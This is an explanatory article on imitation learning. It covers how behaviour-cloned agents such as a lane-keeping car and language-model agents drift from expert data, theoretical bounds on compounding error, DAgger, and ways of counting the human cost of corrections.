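# The cost of human correction when imitation-trained agents drift off the expert distribution

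## What goes wrong when an agent copies an expert, and what counts as a correction?

Imitation learning trains an agent on records of how an expert behaves. The expert may be a person, a program or a stronger model. It performs a task, the developers record what it did in each situation, and a learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces those choices. Engineers have built self-driving cars, autonomous helicopters, robot arms and game players this way. Its appeal is mostly practical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that showing a robot how to grasp something is often simple, while writing a formula that rewards good grasping is hard. The agent also doesn't need to explore by trial and error.

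A well-known weakness of imitation training is that the records cover only the situations the expert got into, and an agent with small faults gets into others. Someone then has to show the agent what to do there. If this is done by a human overseer, a person who watches the running agent and corrects it, it takes human time. How much time depends partly on what counts as a correction.

### The lane-keeping car

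A simple example is a car that only has to stay in its lane for ten minutes. Ten times a second, its computer receives a camera image and sends a steering command. The image is the *state*, the command is the *action*, and the rule that turns one into the other is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. The drive has 6,000 steps, a number called the *horizon* and written H. A *demonstration* is a record of every image and command from one complete drive by the human expert. The literature calls any complete run a *trajectory*, whether the human or the policy is driving.

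*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use demonstrations. Developers treat each recorded step as a separate exercise in which the policy must predict, from the image, what the driver did with the wheel. Training minimises the share of recorded steps on which the policy's action differs from the driver's. A common alternative is to minimise a smoother penalty, log(1/p) for each step, where p is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action. The expert is not needed after the recordings are made.

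If the driver is good and keeps to the middle of the lane, the *expert distribution*, the mix of states the expert reaches when acting by itself, consists of roads seen from the middle. When the trained policy drives, it may steer a little too far to the right on one image, so that the next image shows the road from 20 centimetres off centre. Training included few or no such images, so the network has to extrapolate, and a poor extrapolation takes the car further off centre, where the images are even less familiar. *Distribution shift* is the gap between the states seen in training and the states the agent reaches on its own. *Compounding error* is the resulting growth of total error with task length.

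A good score on held-out recordings does not guarantee that a policy will recover when it drifts. Two policies can match the driver on every centred image yet behave differently at the edge of the lane, where one steers back and the other continues onto the verge. Both would score the same on the recordings, and another hundred hours of the same careful driving would not distinguish them unless the driver sometimes strayed from the centre.

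### ALVINN and the shifted camera

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes. Pomerleau wanted to train the network on real images taken while a person drove, but warned in *ALVINN* (1988) that examples of accurate driving alone would not be enough, because the network also needs examples of getting back to the road centre after a mistake.

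The solution was to generate examples of recovery in software. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), software turns each camera image into 14 more, shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, to show the road as it would look from a van out of position. It also computes a new steering label for each altered image, assuming that the van should steer to the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver was originally aiming for. A variant in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) makes seven shifts to each side in steps of 0.25 metres. Training took about five minutes, with a person driving at about 4 miles per hour, and some 50 rounds of capturing an image and updating the network. At 14 altered images a round, this produced roughly 700 examples of recovery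 without requiring the driver to leave the middle of the road.

Those corrections took no human time because Pomerleau knew where the camera sat relative to the ground and had a formula for the right steering. Few tasks provide both. Even with ALVINN, the shifts covered only the errors Pomerleau had foreseen. On one ill-defined dirt road, the network came to rely on a ditch along the right-hand side. Shifting the original images could not produce examples with the ditch on the left, and the van swerved from side to side when it drove the same road in the other direction.

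Later driving systems used variations of this idea. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes cars with two extra cameras, one angled left and one angled right, whose images show what the car would see if it pointed the wrong way. Images from the left camera are labeled "turn right". Another method adds noise to the steering so that the car drifts and the driver has to react, and the recorded data then includes real recoveries.

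### Language models copy experts too

Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations, which means training it further on examples of good responses, is also behaviour cloning. In a chat, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. For an agent that uses tools, the state includes the commands it has issued and their results. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates graphical interfaces, where each training example is one step of a task. The state is made up of the user's instruction, the model's recent responses and the current screen. The action is the target response, which contains a chain of reasoning and the operation to carry out. The training penalty applies only to the response.

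During training, the agent sees states from the expert's runs, but in use it conditions on its own output, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains for agents that browse the web. A bad early choice therefore stays in the history that later turns depend on. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) gives the example of choosing the wrong tool near the start, which can lead to a state that training never covered and then to further errors through the rest of the episode. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this drift by representing agents' runs as points in a numerical space, and found that the shift away from the expert's states worsened as a run went on.

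The right reply in a conversation can't be calculated from a geometric shift, such as a move of 0.25 metres to the left, so a person or another model has to look at the actual state and supply an answer. Xiaomi's developers therefore mix corrected actions into the training data so that the model learns to recover from erroneous states.

A language model's "step" may be a single word fragment or a whole turn, and this ambiguity affects everything said about long tasks. A run of 50 turns can contain many thousands of fragments, so its horizon is short or long depending on which one counts as a step.

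### Regret, reward range and "realizable"

Measuring the harm from the shift requires a score. Suppose the car earns one point for every step it spends in its lane, and J is the total a policy earns on average. *Regret* is J(expert) − J(learner), or how much worse the agent does than the expert it copies. If the human driver averages 5,990 points out of 6,000 and the cloned policy averages 5,400, the regret is 590. The points are used only to evaluate the learner, which never receives them. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, even a bad one, so an agent with zero regret relative to a bad driver drives just as badly on average.

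The *reward range*, R, is the largest total reward that one episode can yield. If the agent earns one point per step, R equals H, which is 6,000 here. If it earns a single point for finishing the drive without leaving the lane, R is 1. The same driving can produce a regret in the hundreds or below one, so a claim that regret "grows with the horizon" may reflect only a larger reward scale. Foster and colleagues therefore keep R and H separate.

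A problem is *realizable* if the learner can represent the expert's policy. ALVINN shrank each image to 30 by 32 pixels, so if a driver steers around a pothole too small to show at that resolution, no setting of the network's weights can express the driver's rule, and no number of demonstrations will remove the resulting errors. Much of the theory assumes realizability because without it the effects of a limited network are hard to separate from those of distribution shift. The assumption is strong for a human expert, who also remembers, listens and checks the mirrors. Even when it holds, a finite set of recordings may not be enough to identify the expert's policy.

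### Four ways to count a correction

Suppose the developers now decide to correct the car on its own mistakes. Researchers count such help in four different units:

- A *labelled trajectory* is a full run by the agent with the expert's action attached to every one of its H states.
- A *labelled state* is the expert's action for one state that the agent reached.
- A *takeover* is a stretch during which the overseer controls the agent directly.
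- A *minute of human watching* is a minute in which a person has to attend to the agent, whether or not they do anything.

The table shows them applied to one ten-minute drive by the car, assuming that a person takes two seconds to label a still image and that a takeover lasts six seconds.

| What the person does | Labelled trajectories | Labelled states | Takeovers | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
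| Labels every image afterwards | 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Labels 60 images from the drive afterwards | 0 | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| Rides along and takes over twice | 0 | 120 | 2 | 10 |

The overseer who rode along took over only twice and steered for 12 seconds, or 2 per cent of the drive, but had to be in the car for all ten minutes. A fresh demonstration would have taken the same human time and produced 6,000 recorded steps instead of 120. Labelling 60 images afterwards takes two minutes of human time if the car can make its mistakes alone, in a simulator or on a closed track. On a public road somebody also has to sit in the car during the drive, which raises the total to twelve minutes.

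Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, define the *cost ratio* (c) as the cost of one interactive label divided by the cost of one recorded expert step. They assume that c is at least 1 and depends on the application. In the car, a recorded step takes a tenth of a second of the driver's time, so a two-second label gives c = 20. For the takeovers, c depends on whether the time spent watching counts. If only hands-on time counts, each corrected step also takes a tenth of a second, and c is 1. If watching counts too, the 120 labels took 600 seconds, or five seconds each, and c is 50.

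Li and Zhang note in a footnote that a short stretch of corrective control may take less effort than labelling each state in it. In the car example, correction takes six seconds and labelling the same 60 states takes two minutes, so correction is clearly quicker if time spent watching is not counted. The choice of unit also affects theoretical results. Foster and colleagues count trajectories and find no general reduction from interaction, whereas Li and Zhang count states and prove that interaction can reduce the number needed.

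Published figures often omit the time a person spends watching the agent. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) scored a lane-keeping network by counting a simulated intervention each time the car strayed more than a metre from the centre line. Each intervention counted as six seconds, the time a person would need to take the wheel, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. "Autonomy" was the percentage of driving time that remained after subtracting those seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90 per cent, and the ride-along in the table would score 98 per cent. This is a fair measure of the driving, but it doesn't include the time a passenger spends watching between interventions.

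Ten years later the same gap remains in robotics. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, trained robots on household and table-top tasks over four rounds of correction, and by the last round average takeover time per episode had fallen by 72 per cent. But operators supervised throughout, and the researchers left measuring total operator time to future work. A low intervention count can even be a bad sign, since Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that intervening less may reduce cost but withholding necessary help undermines safety.

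Takeovers also vary in how useful they are for training. People take the wheel late, and sometimes unnecessarily. The record of a late takeover contains the car's mistake and the rescue, but no expert action for the seconds when a small correction would have been enough. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses this by moving the recorded human correction earlier in half-second steps, much as Pomerleau shifted images sideways. Some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area, so the method needs other candidate paths to fall back on.

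*Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of human time. Two operators spent four eight-hour days recording 600 robot demonstrations. This produced 24 hours of recordings and took 64 person-hours, including preparation, scene resets and breaks. At that rate, the car's ten-minute demonstration would take about 27 minutes of work. One operator then supervised four robots at once while a software agent made the corrections, and gathered another 600 usable trajectories in six or seven hours, depending on the robot model. Zheng and colleagues count all of those hours, including time when the operator did not intervene. They did not log the labour of preparing and debugging the simulations, so the total is too low.

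## How fast do errors grow with the length of the task?

How much correction an agent needs depends on how badly it does without any. Theorists have proved that a cloned policy's regret can grow with the square of the task's length, that under other conditions it need not grow with length at all, and that it can also grow exponentially. These results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the actions and what the learner can represent. Which result applies to a given agent depends on which assumptions fit it.

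### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The lane-keeping car shows where the square comes from. Suppose that, in the states the driver reaches, the clone chooses a different action from the driver with probability e at each step. In the worst case, the clone earns no reward for the rest of the drive after a mistake.

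By step t the clone has had t chances to slip, so the probability that it has already slipped is at most te. Its expected loss at that step is at most te points, and over the whole drive at most

e(1 + 2 + … + H) = eH(H + 1)/2 ≈ eH²/2.

With e = 0.001, the clone loses about 5 points out of 100 in a task of 100 steps and 500 out of 1,000 in a task of 1,000 steps, so the loss grows a hundredfold when the task is ten times as long.

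Adding up the chances in this way overstates the loss on long tasks, because a clone can make its first mistake only once. The table compares the bound with the exact expected loss when each step has an independent 0.001 chance of a mistake. It also shows the loss if an overseer corrects every mistake immediately, so that each one adds only one point to the loss.

| Steps in the task | Loss with instant correction (eH) | Quadratic bound (eH²/2) | Exact loss without correction |
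|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 368 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 18,000 | 5,003 |

For the ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps, the bound is useless because it exceeds the 6,000 points the car has to lose. The loss grows quadratically while eH is well below 1, then grows more slowly as it approaches the maximum possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as min{H, eH²}. This version drops the factor of one half because its e is an average over the task, and the errors may cluster near the start, with almost the whole task still to come. The table also shows why correction is attractive. Six well-timed corrections would save this car about 5,000 points, although someone has to be watching when each one is needed.

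Error growth also depends on how the task is scored. If the score depends only on whether the last step ends well, mistakes can lower it by one point at most, so the expected loss is no more than the chance of making a mistake, which is at most eH. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) obtains this linear bound by changing only the scoring in Ross and Bagnell's proof.

Errors can grow quadratically with the length of the task, even when the task has only three states. In an example from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the agent makes one choice in a starting state, then stays permanently in either a good state, which adds a point at every step, or a bad state, which subtracts one. The expert chooses the good state 90 per cent of the time and the clone 85 per cent. Points count for slightly less at each later step, by a factor of γ, so the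 task has an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

The clone loses 9.9 points relative to the expert at an effective length of 100 steps and 99.9 points at 1,000 steps. The two policies differ only in the starting state, which makes up 1 per cent of the shorter task and 0.1 per cent of the longer one. The average error rate therefore falls tenfold while the loss rises about tenfold, so the loss per unit of error is about a hundred times greater in the longer task.

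The clone in this example loses an eighth of the expert's total in both tasks, so it is no worse at the longer one. Much of the quadratic growth arises because computing e spreads one important decision over a growing number of unimportant steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes a related point about Ross and Bagnell's own worst case, in which a learner needs only one demonstration to bring its regret to zero. The bound relates regret to the error rate but doesn't cover how much data it takes to reach a given error rate.

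Whether a learner can recover from a mistake depends on the environment. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) illustrates this with two small tasks. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state missing from the demonstrations and keep choosing wrongly until time runs out, but a correction after the first mistake would help. In CLIFF, a single wrong action puts the learner in a state it can't leave, so a correction after the mistake would come too late.

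Knowing how the world responds to actions also helps, because the learner can then plan a way back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for a deterministic expert and a small, countable set of states, this knowledge lowers the best achievable growth from H² to H^1.5. A clone trained only on pairs of images and steering commands lacks this knowledge, which a driver uses to steer back when leaving the road.

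### Why the horizon can drop out

The quadratic bound takes e as given. Foster and colleagues instead bounded regret in terms of n, the number of complete demonstrations, and |Π|, the number of policies in the set Π that the learner can choose from. For a deterministic expert, which always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty has regret of order R log|Π|/n. The horizon affects this bound only through R, which grows when longer tasks offer more total reward.

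The logarithmic penalty suits this purpose because summing log(1/p) over the steps of a drive gives log(1/P), where P is the probability that the policy assigns to the driver's whole sequence of actions. Minimising the sum therefore makes complete recorded drives as probable as possible.

When every candidate policy is deterministic, a short argument gives a bound of this form. Take a candidate that would depart from the driver somewhere on a fraction p of complete drives. It matches all n recorded drives with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any such bad one matches all the recordings is at most |Π| exp(−pn). If the developers will accept a chance δ of being misled, they can set this equal to δ and solve for p:

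p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate that fits every recording will depart from the driver on at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/n of drives. Its drive matches the driver's until it departs, and a drive on which it departs can score at most R worse, so regret is at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the clone departs on at most 1.7 per cent of drives, whether a drive has 100 steps or 6,000. For a neural network, log|Π| stands for a measure of complexity that is hard to determine, so the formula is more useful for showing how regret scales than for predicting its size.

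This is compatible with the quadratic bound because Ross and Bagnell's formula holds the error rate per step constant as the task gets longer, while this result holds the number of demonstrations constant. With a fixed number of demonstrations, a longer task supplies more recorded steps. If the clone's departures are isolated slips, its error rate is about p/H, which falls as H rises. Substituting p/H for e changes eH²/2 to pH/2, which is a constant share of the points available.

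Task length still matters to anyone paying for the expert's time, because a thousand demonstrations of a 1,000-step task take ten times as long to record as a thousand of a 100-step task. A budget of a million recorded steps covers 10,000 demonstrations of the 100-step task, 1,000 of the 1,000-step task or 167 of the ten-minute drive. With the same million candidates, the guaranteed limit on departures is then 0.17 per cent, 1.7 per cent and 10 per cent, respectively. At one point per step, those limits are 0.17, 17 and about 600 points. The limit in points grows a hundredfold between 100 and 1,000 steps, so it again grows with the square of task length when data is measured in expert hours.

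The result has two main conditions: the driver's own policy must be among the candidates (realizability), and the learner must apply one policy throughout the task. A lane-keeping network uses the same weights in the first minute and the ninth, so what it learns in one carries over to the other. If each step needed a separate rule, log|Π| would grow in proportion to H, and with a point per step the bound would become quadratic again. That fits the worst case described by Rajaraman and colleagues, where no learner working from demonstrations alone can do better than order |S|H²/n, with |S| the number of states. At each step the learner may reach a state for which it never saw the expert's action, and these chances accumulate.

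Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to copy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple bound on the loss for such experts. The bound still doesn't depend on the horizon, but it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In the example of a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, it is 18 per cent of the reward range instead of 1.7 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant to human demonstrations because people rarely steer the same way twice.

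Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Regret did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew. Both tests used learners able to represent their experts, so they support the theorem where its conditions hold but don't show that the conditions hold for human driving.

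### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Steering angles are continuous, so a clone will almost never reproduce the driver's angle exactly. If it is off by a hundredth of a degree every time, counting disagreements gives an error rate of 100 per cent, so it is more useful to measure the size of the error. Whether that error grows depends on whether the physical system shrinks small deviations or enlarges them. If a deviation grows by 5 per cent a step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

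Errors can grow exponentially with H even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed problems in which the system is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. On these problems, any learner that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, or one with the same random noise added in every state, can have an error in use that is exponentially larger in H than the error achievable on the expert's states. The result covers every algorithm that learns such a policy only from demonstrations, so a better training penalty doesn't help.

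The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system they came from. Both systems settle down by themselves, so doing nothing would be safe in either, but a policy that does nothing copies neither expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a simple policy cannot match the demonstrations and also keep both systems steady, so small errors compound in one of the two.

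In a simulation comparing several learners on a system of this kind, ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared-error penalty drifted badly. Sending random commands, or none at all, gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and by the end both had done better than every learned policy. The system was built to be hard, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often real robots behave this way. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, regret did not grow with the horizon.

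More complicated policies did better in the simulation. A diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action, drifted less than ordinary cloning. The theorem does not cover this policy because its randomness can differ from state to state. *Action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before observing the state again, helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues tried chunks of four and eight actions. Chunking gives errors fewer chances to feed back into the policy's decisions, but it also makes the robot slower to respond when something goes wrong.

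Better data can also limit the growth of errors. With simple behaviour cloning, errors compound only to a limited extent if the expert's control keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's usual path. Some developers of self-driving cars get more spread by adding noise to the driver's steering. Knowledge of the dynamics would also help, though using it might take an impractical amount of computation.

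If the system itself may be unstable, no method that sees only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever policy it uses. To prevent it, the learner has to practise on the system or get help from the expert while it runs.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

The guarantees for the logarithmic penalty assume realizability. This assumption fails when the driver steers around potholes too small for the camera to detect, a failure theorists call *misspecification*. It may also fail when a small language model is trained to copy a large one.

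Rohatgi and colleagues studied sequence models in this case. They measured how far a model is from the expert by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions over whole sequences are identical and grows as they differ. In their examples, the best available model is within a squared distance of ε² of the expert, but training with the logarithmic penalty picks a model whose squared distance is of order ε²H, until it reaches order 1. If ε² is 0.0001, the best model is nearly indistinguishable from the expert, but over 1,000 steps the trained model's squared distance could be of order 0.1.

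The logarithmic penalty used in training is partly responsible for amplifying the error. It has no upper limit, so a model that gives almost no probability to something the expert does is penalized heavily, even if the expert does it rarely. Training may then produce a model that avoids those rare penalties but copies the rest less well. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the logarithmic penalty does not amplify the error if some available model is close to the expert by a stricter measure that rules out such extreme mismatches.

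A different algorithm could in principle avoid this problem, because the demonstrations contain enough information to get within a constant factor of the best model at any length. But the known method requires an optimisation too difficult for practical use. Any method that trains by summing a loss over separate steps has error amplification of order H in the worst case, and the training objectives of interactive imitation are of this kind. Corrections change which states appear in the data without expanding what the learner can represent.

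Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for this effect in a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The expert saw the full state of the simulation, while the learner saw only the three most recent observations, so it could not always work out what the expert was responding to. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, scaled the reward so that an episode could earn at most 1, and divided the result by the learner's average prediction error. If errors did not compound, this ratio would stay the same as the horizon grew.

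Error rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning. It rose less for DAgger, the standard interactive method, which runs the learner, has the expert label the states it reached and retrains on the enlarged data. Foster and colleagues had found that error stayed flat in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues contrast the two results and suggest that misspecification, where the learner can't represent the expert, is a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than too few demonstrations. That seems plausible, though it rests partly on comparing two studies with different set-ups. A test that changed only what the learner could see would give stronger evidence.

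Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They asked why robots do better with action chunking, which means carrying out several actions in a row without using new observations. The usual explanation is that chunking reduces compounding error. They proposed instead that it helps because human demonstrators rely on memory, which most robot policies lack. For example, a person may pause before inserting a part, and a policy that sees only the last two images can't tell how long the pause has lasted.

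Zeng and colleagues' main task was a simulated robot picking up a table leg and screwing it into a table top. The policy always predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many of these it carried out, from 1 to 15, before taking a new observation. When the demonstrations came from people, an intermediate number worked best. When they came from a program that used only information in the last two images, taking a new observation after every action worked best. After pauses and repeated alignment movements were added to that program, an intermediate number was best again. Policies trained on human demonstrations often failed by hovering over the part or repeatedly lining it up without moving on.

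Compounding error mattered when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the policy did best when it carried out four actions before looking again. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference only slightly towards looking sooner. An earlier study found that long stretches without looking helped even when the expert was memoryless. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the study used too few demonstrations, or that its expert, which succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, was not effectively memoryless after its failures were filtered out.

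They then added 40 corrections in each of three rounds. For each correction, they marked where a failed run had gone wrong, returned the simulation to that point and recorded the expert finishing the task. The corrections mainly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions and bad screwing. They did not stop the repeated alignment in policies trained on the expert with memory. These corrections came from that expert, so they contained the same unexplained pauses and may have reinforced the repeated alignment.

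Giving the policy a longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that were given 12 to 20 recent images and took a new observation after fewer than four actions reached 93.2 per cent success, against 90.6 per cent for the best policy with two images. On two real robot tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, going from two images to eight also raised the success rate, and it shortened the best interval between observations from eight actions to two.

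This is a reason for anyone paying for corrections to find out why an agent fails before asking people to demonstrate more recoveries. If the agent lacks information that the expert used, another correction may only add an example of behaviour it can't predict from its inputs.

### Failure rates in language-model agents

Language models choose from a finite list of word fragments, so the exponential result for continuous actions does not apply to them directly, but misspecification is still a problem. Rohatgi and colleagues give two likely sources of it: training a model of limited capacity on highly varied internet text, and training a weak model to copy a strong one. Their results are mathematical and do not measure how fast agents' errors grow in practice.

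The simplest way to relate an agent's success to the length of its task is the constant-hazard model that Toby Ord put forward in 2025. The agent has the same chance h of failing at every step, so errors do not compound, and one failure ends the task. It completes a task of H steps with probability (1 − h)^H. With h = 0.001, it completes 90 per cent of 100-step tasks, half of 693-step tasks and 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. The table for the lane-keeping car is based on these same probabilities of avoiding a first mistake.

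Falling success on longer tasks is weak evidence of distribution shift, because an agent that never leaves familiar states will still fail more often when it has more chances to fail. If errors were compounding, the failure rate per turn would rise during the run. For example, an agent that fails on 1 per cent of turns throughout completes about 61 per cent of 50-turn tasks. So does an agent whose failure rate starts at 0.5 per cent and climbs steadily to 1.5 per cent by turn 50. If the second agent's rate keeps climbing at the same pace, it completes about 22 per cent of 100-turn tasks, against 37 per cent for the first.

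Whether length is measured in turns or word fragments matters less here. A failure rate of 2 per cent per turn over 50 turns, at 400 fragments a turn, is the same as 0.005 per cent per fragment over 20,000 fragments. Either way, an agent that carries on after each failure averages one failure per run, and about 37 per cent of runs have no failures.

A failure rate that rises during a task can have causes other than earlier mistakes. The later parts of the task may be harder, or the history may have become too long for the model to use well. A more direct test gives the model the same decision at the same turn and changes only whether the history contains its earlier mistakes or a corrected version of them. Any difference in accuracy is then due to the mistakes. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* measures drift as a distance between states. This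 covers only part of how errors grow, because the distance alone does not give the rate of new errors.

Some agents also repair their own mistakes. An agent that runs a faulty command, reads the error message and tries again can still complete the task, so its success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if every error caused failure. The important number for an overseer is the rate of mistakes the agent does not repair. If that rate is constant at 1 per cent per turn, and a correction always puts the agent back on course, a 100-turn task needs one correction on average and a 1,000-turn task needs ten. If uncorrected mistakes make later ones more likely, correcting early also prevents some later mistakes, so there is less to repair.

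## When does correcting the agent on its own runs save labels?

In *interactive imitation*, the agent acts, and the expert labels the states it reaches or takes over there. Such a label usually costs more than a step of a recorded demonstration, so it is worth collecting only if it teaches the agent more. Whether it does depends on how much one wrong action can hurt the agent's performance, and on whether the expert labels whole runs or single states.

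### How DAgger works

Ross and Bagnell's first interactive method trained a separate policy for every step of the task, in order, so that each policy learned from states the earlier ones had led to. The lane-keeping car would need 6,000 policies, trained one after another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method that trains one policy for all the steps. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the car it would work like this:

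1. A person drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. For every image the car reaches, the person gives the steering command they would have used, but the car follows the policy.
3. The developers add the new images and commands to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

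Early policies may drive so badly that they collect many images a competent policy would never see. To limit this, DAgger can let the person do some of the driving. At each step of round i, the car follows the person's command with probability β_i and the policy's command otherwise. Setting β_1 to 1 makes the first round ordinary demonstrations. After that, developers can halve β_i every round or drop it to zero immediately.

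The probability β that the person controls a given step has to fall over the rounds, because the person's commands change which states the car reaches. Even with β at 0.001, about 99.75 per cent of 6,000-step drives would include at least one command from the person. The guarantee for DAgger requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the right joystick position for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. The game ran at five images a second, so 15 laps come to about 50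 minutes of driving.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its runs never showed how to get free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those situations and later policies learned to jump. Halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 for dropping it to zero at once. Reducing β by only 10 per cent a round slowed learning considerably.

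### Why a no-regret learner gives the guarantee

DAgger is hard to analyse because its data keeps changing. Each new policy reaches different states, so a policy that fits all the old data may still fail in the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues handled this by treating training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, the policy drives, and the learner's loss is the share of images from that drive on which the policy disagrees with the expert.

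*Online regret* is the learner's total loss over all rounds minus that of the best single policy chosen after seeing every round's images. The regret used so far instead compares the agent's score with the expert's. A learner has *no regret* if its online regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

DAgger has this property when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters. It always picks the policy that best fits the data so far, so it is always one round behind. But after 100 rounds, another round adds only about 1 per cent to the data and barely changes the best-fitting policy. The extra loss from being behind falls roughly as 1/i in round i, so over N rounds it adds up to about log N, or (log N)/N per round. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so for them this part of the argument is only a guide.

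Suppose the best single policy disagrees with the expert on 0.1 per cent of the images from all the rounds, and online regret adds another 0.1 per cent. The policies DAgger trained then disagreed with the expert on 0.2 per cent of images on average, so at least one of them has an error rate of 0.2 per cent or less. Because each policy's errors were measured on its own drives, that rate applies to the states the policy itself reaches, whereas a cloned policy's error rate applies only to the states the expert reaches.

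The guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. With a few drives per round, the number of rounds in Ross and colleagues' general bound grows with the square of the horizon. For the ten-minute drive, that is 36 million rounds before constants. They thought a finer analysis might reduce this to roughly the horizon. Fifteen rounds were enough in the racing game, so the bound is far too pessimistic there. Gao and colleagues note that DAgger's improved bounds depend on assumptions about the learner and don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

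### Recoverability

A low error rate on the agent's own drives is only useful if the remaining errors are cheap. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from state s if the agent takes action a now and the expert acts from then on. If a* is the expert's action, *recoverability* is

μ = max [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum covers every state, action and step. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and it lies between 0 and R. If the driver can always bring the car back into its lane within a second, μ is about 10 points. If one wrong turn of the wheel can send the car off a bridge, μ can be as high as 6,000.

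Because μ is a maximum, a single dangerous state can determine its value for the whole task. Ross and colleagues' version is slightly less strict because it includes only states the learner reaches.

To see how μ enters the bound, imagine a series of drives. The expert controls the whole of the first one. In the next, the policy controls the first step and the expert the rest, then the policy controls two steps, and so on until it drives alone. Each drive differs from the previous one at a single step, in a state the policy reached by itself. If the policy agrees with the expert there, nothing changes, and if it disagrees, the loss is at most μ. Adding up all H differences gives

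regret ≤ μHε,

where ε is the policy's error rate on its own states. With ε at 0.001 and 6,000 steps, the limit is 6 points if μ is 1 and 60 points if μ is 10. If μ is 6,000, the limit is 36,000 points and tells the developers nothing.

How quickly ε falls depends on the data. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger that trains a separate learner for each step of the task. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and that the expert's policy is in the set Π of candidates. After n runs, each learner has received n labels. A suitable learner starts by giving all |Π| candidates equal weight and, after each label, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the expert's action.

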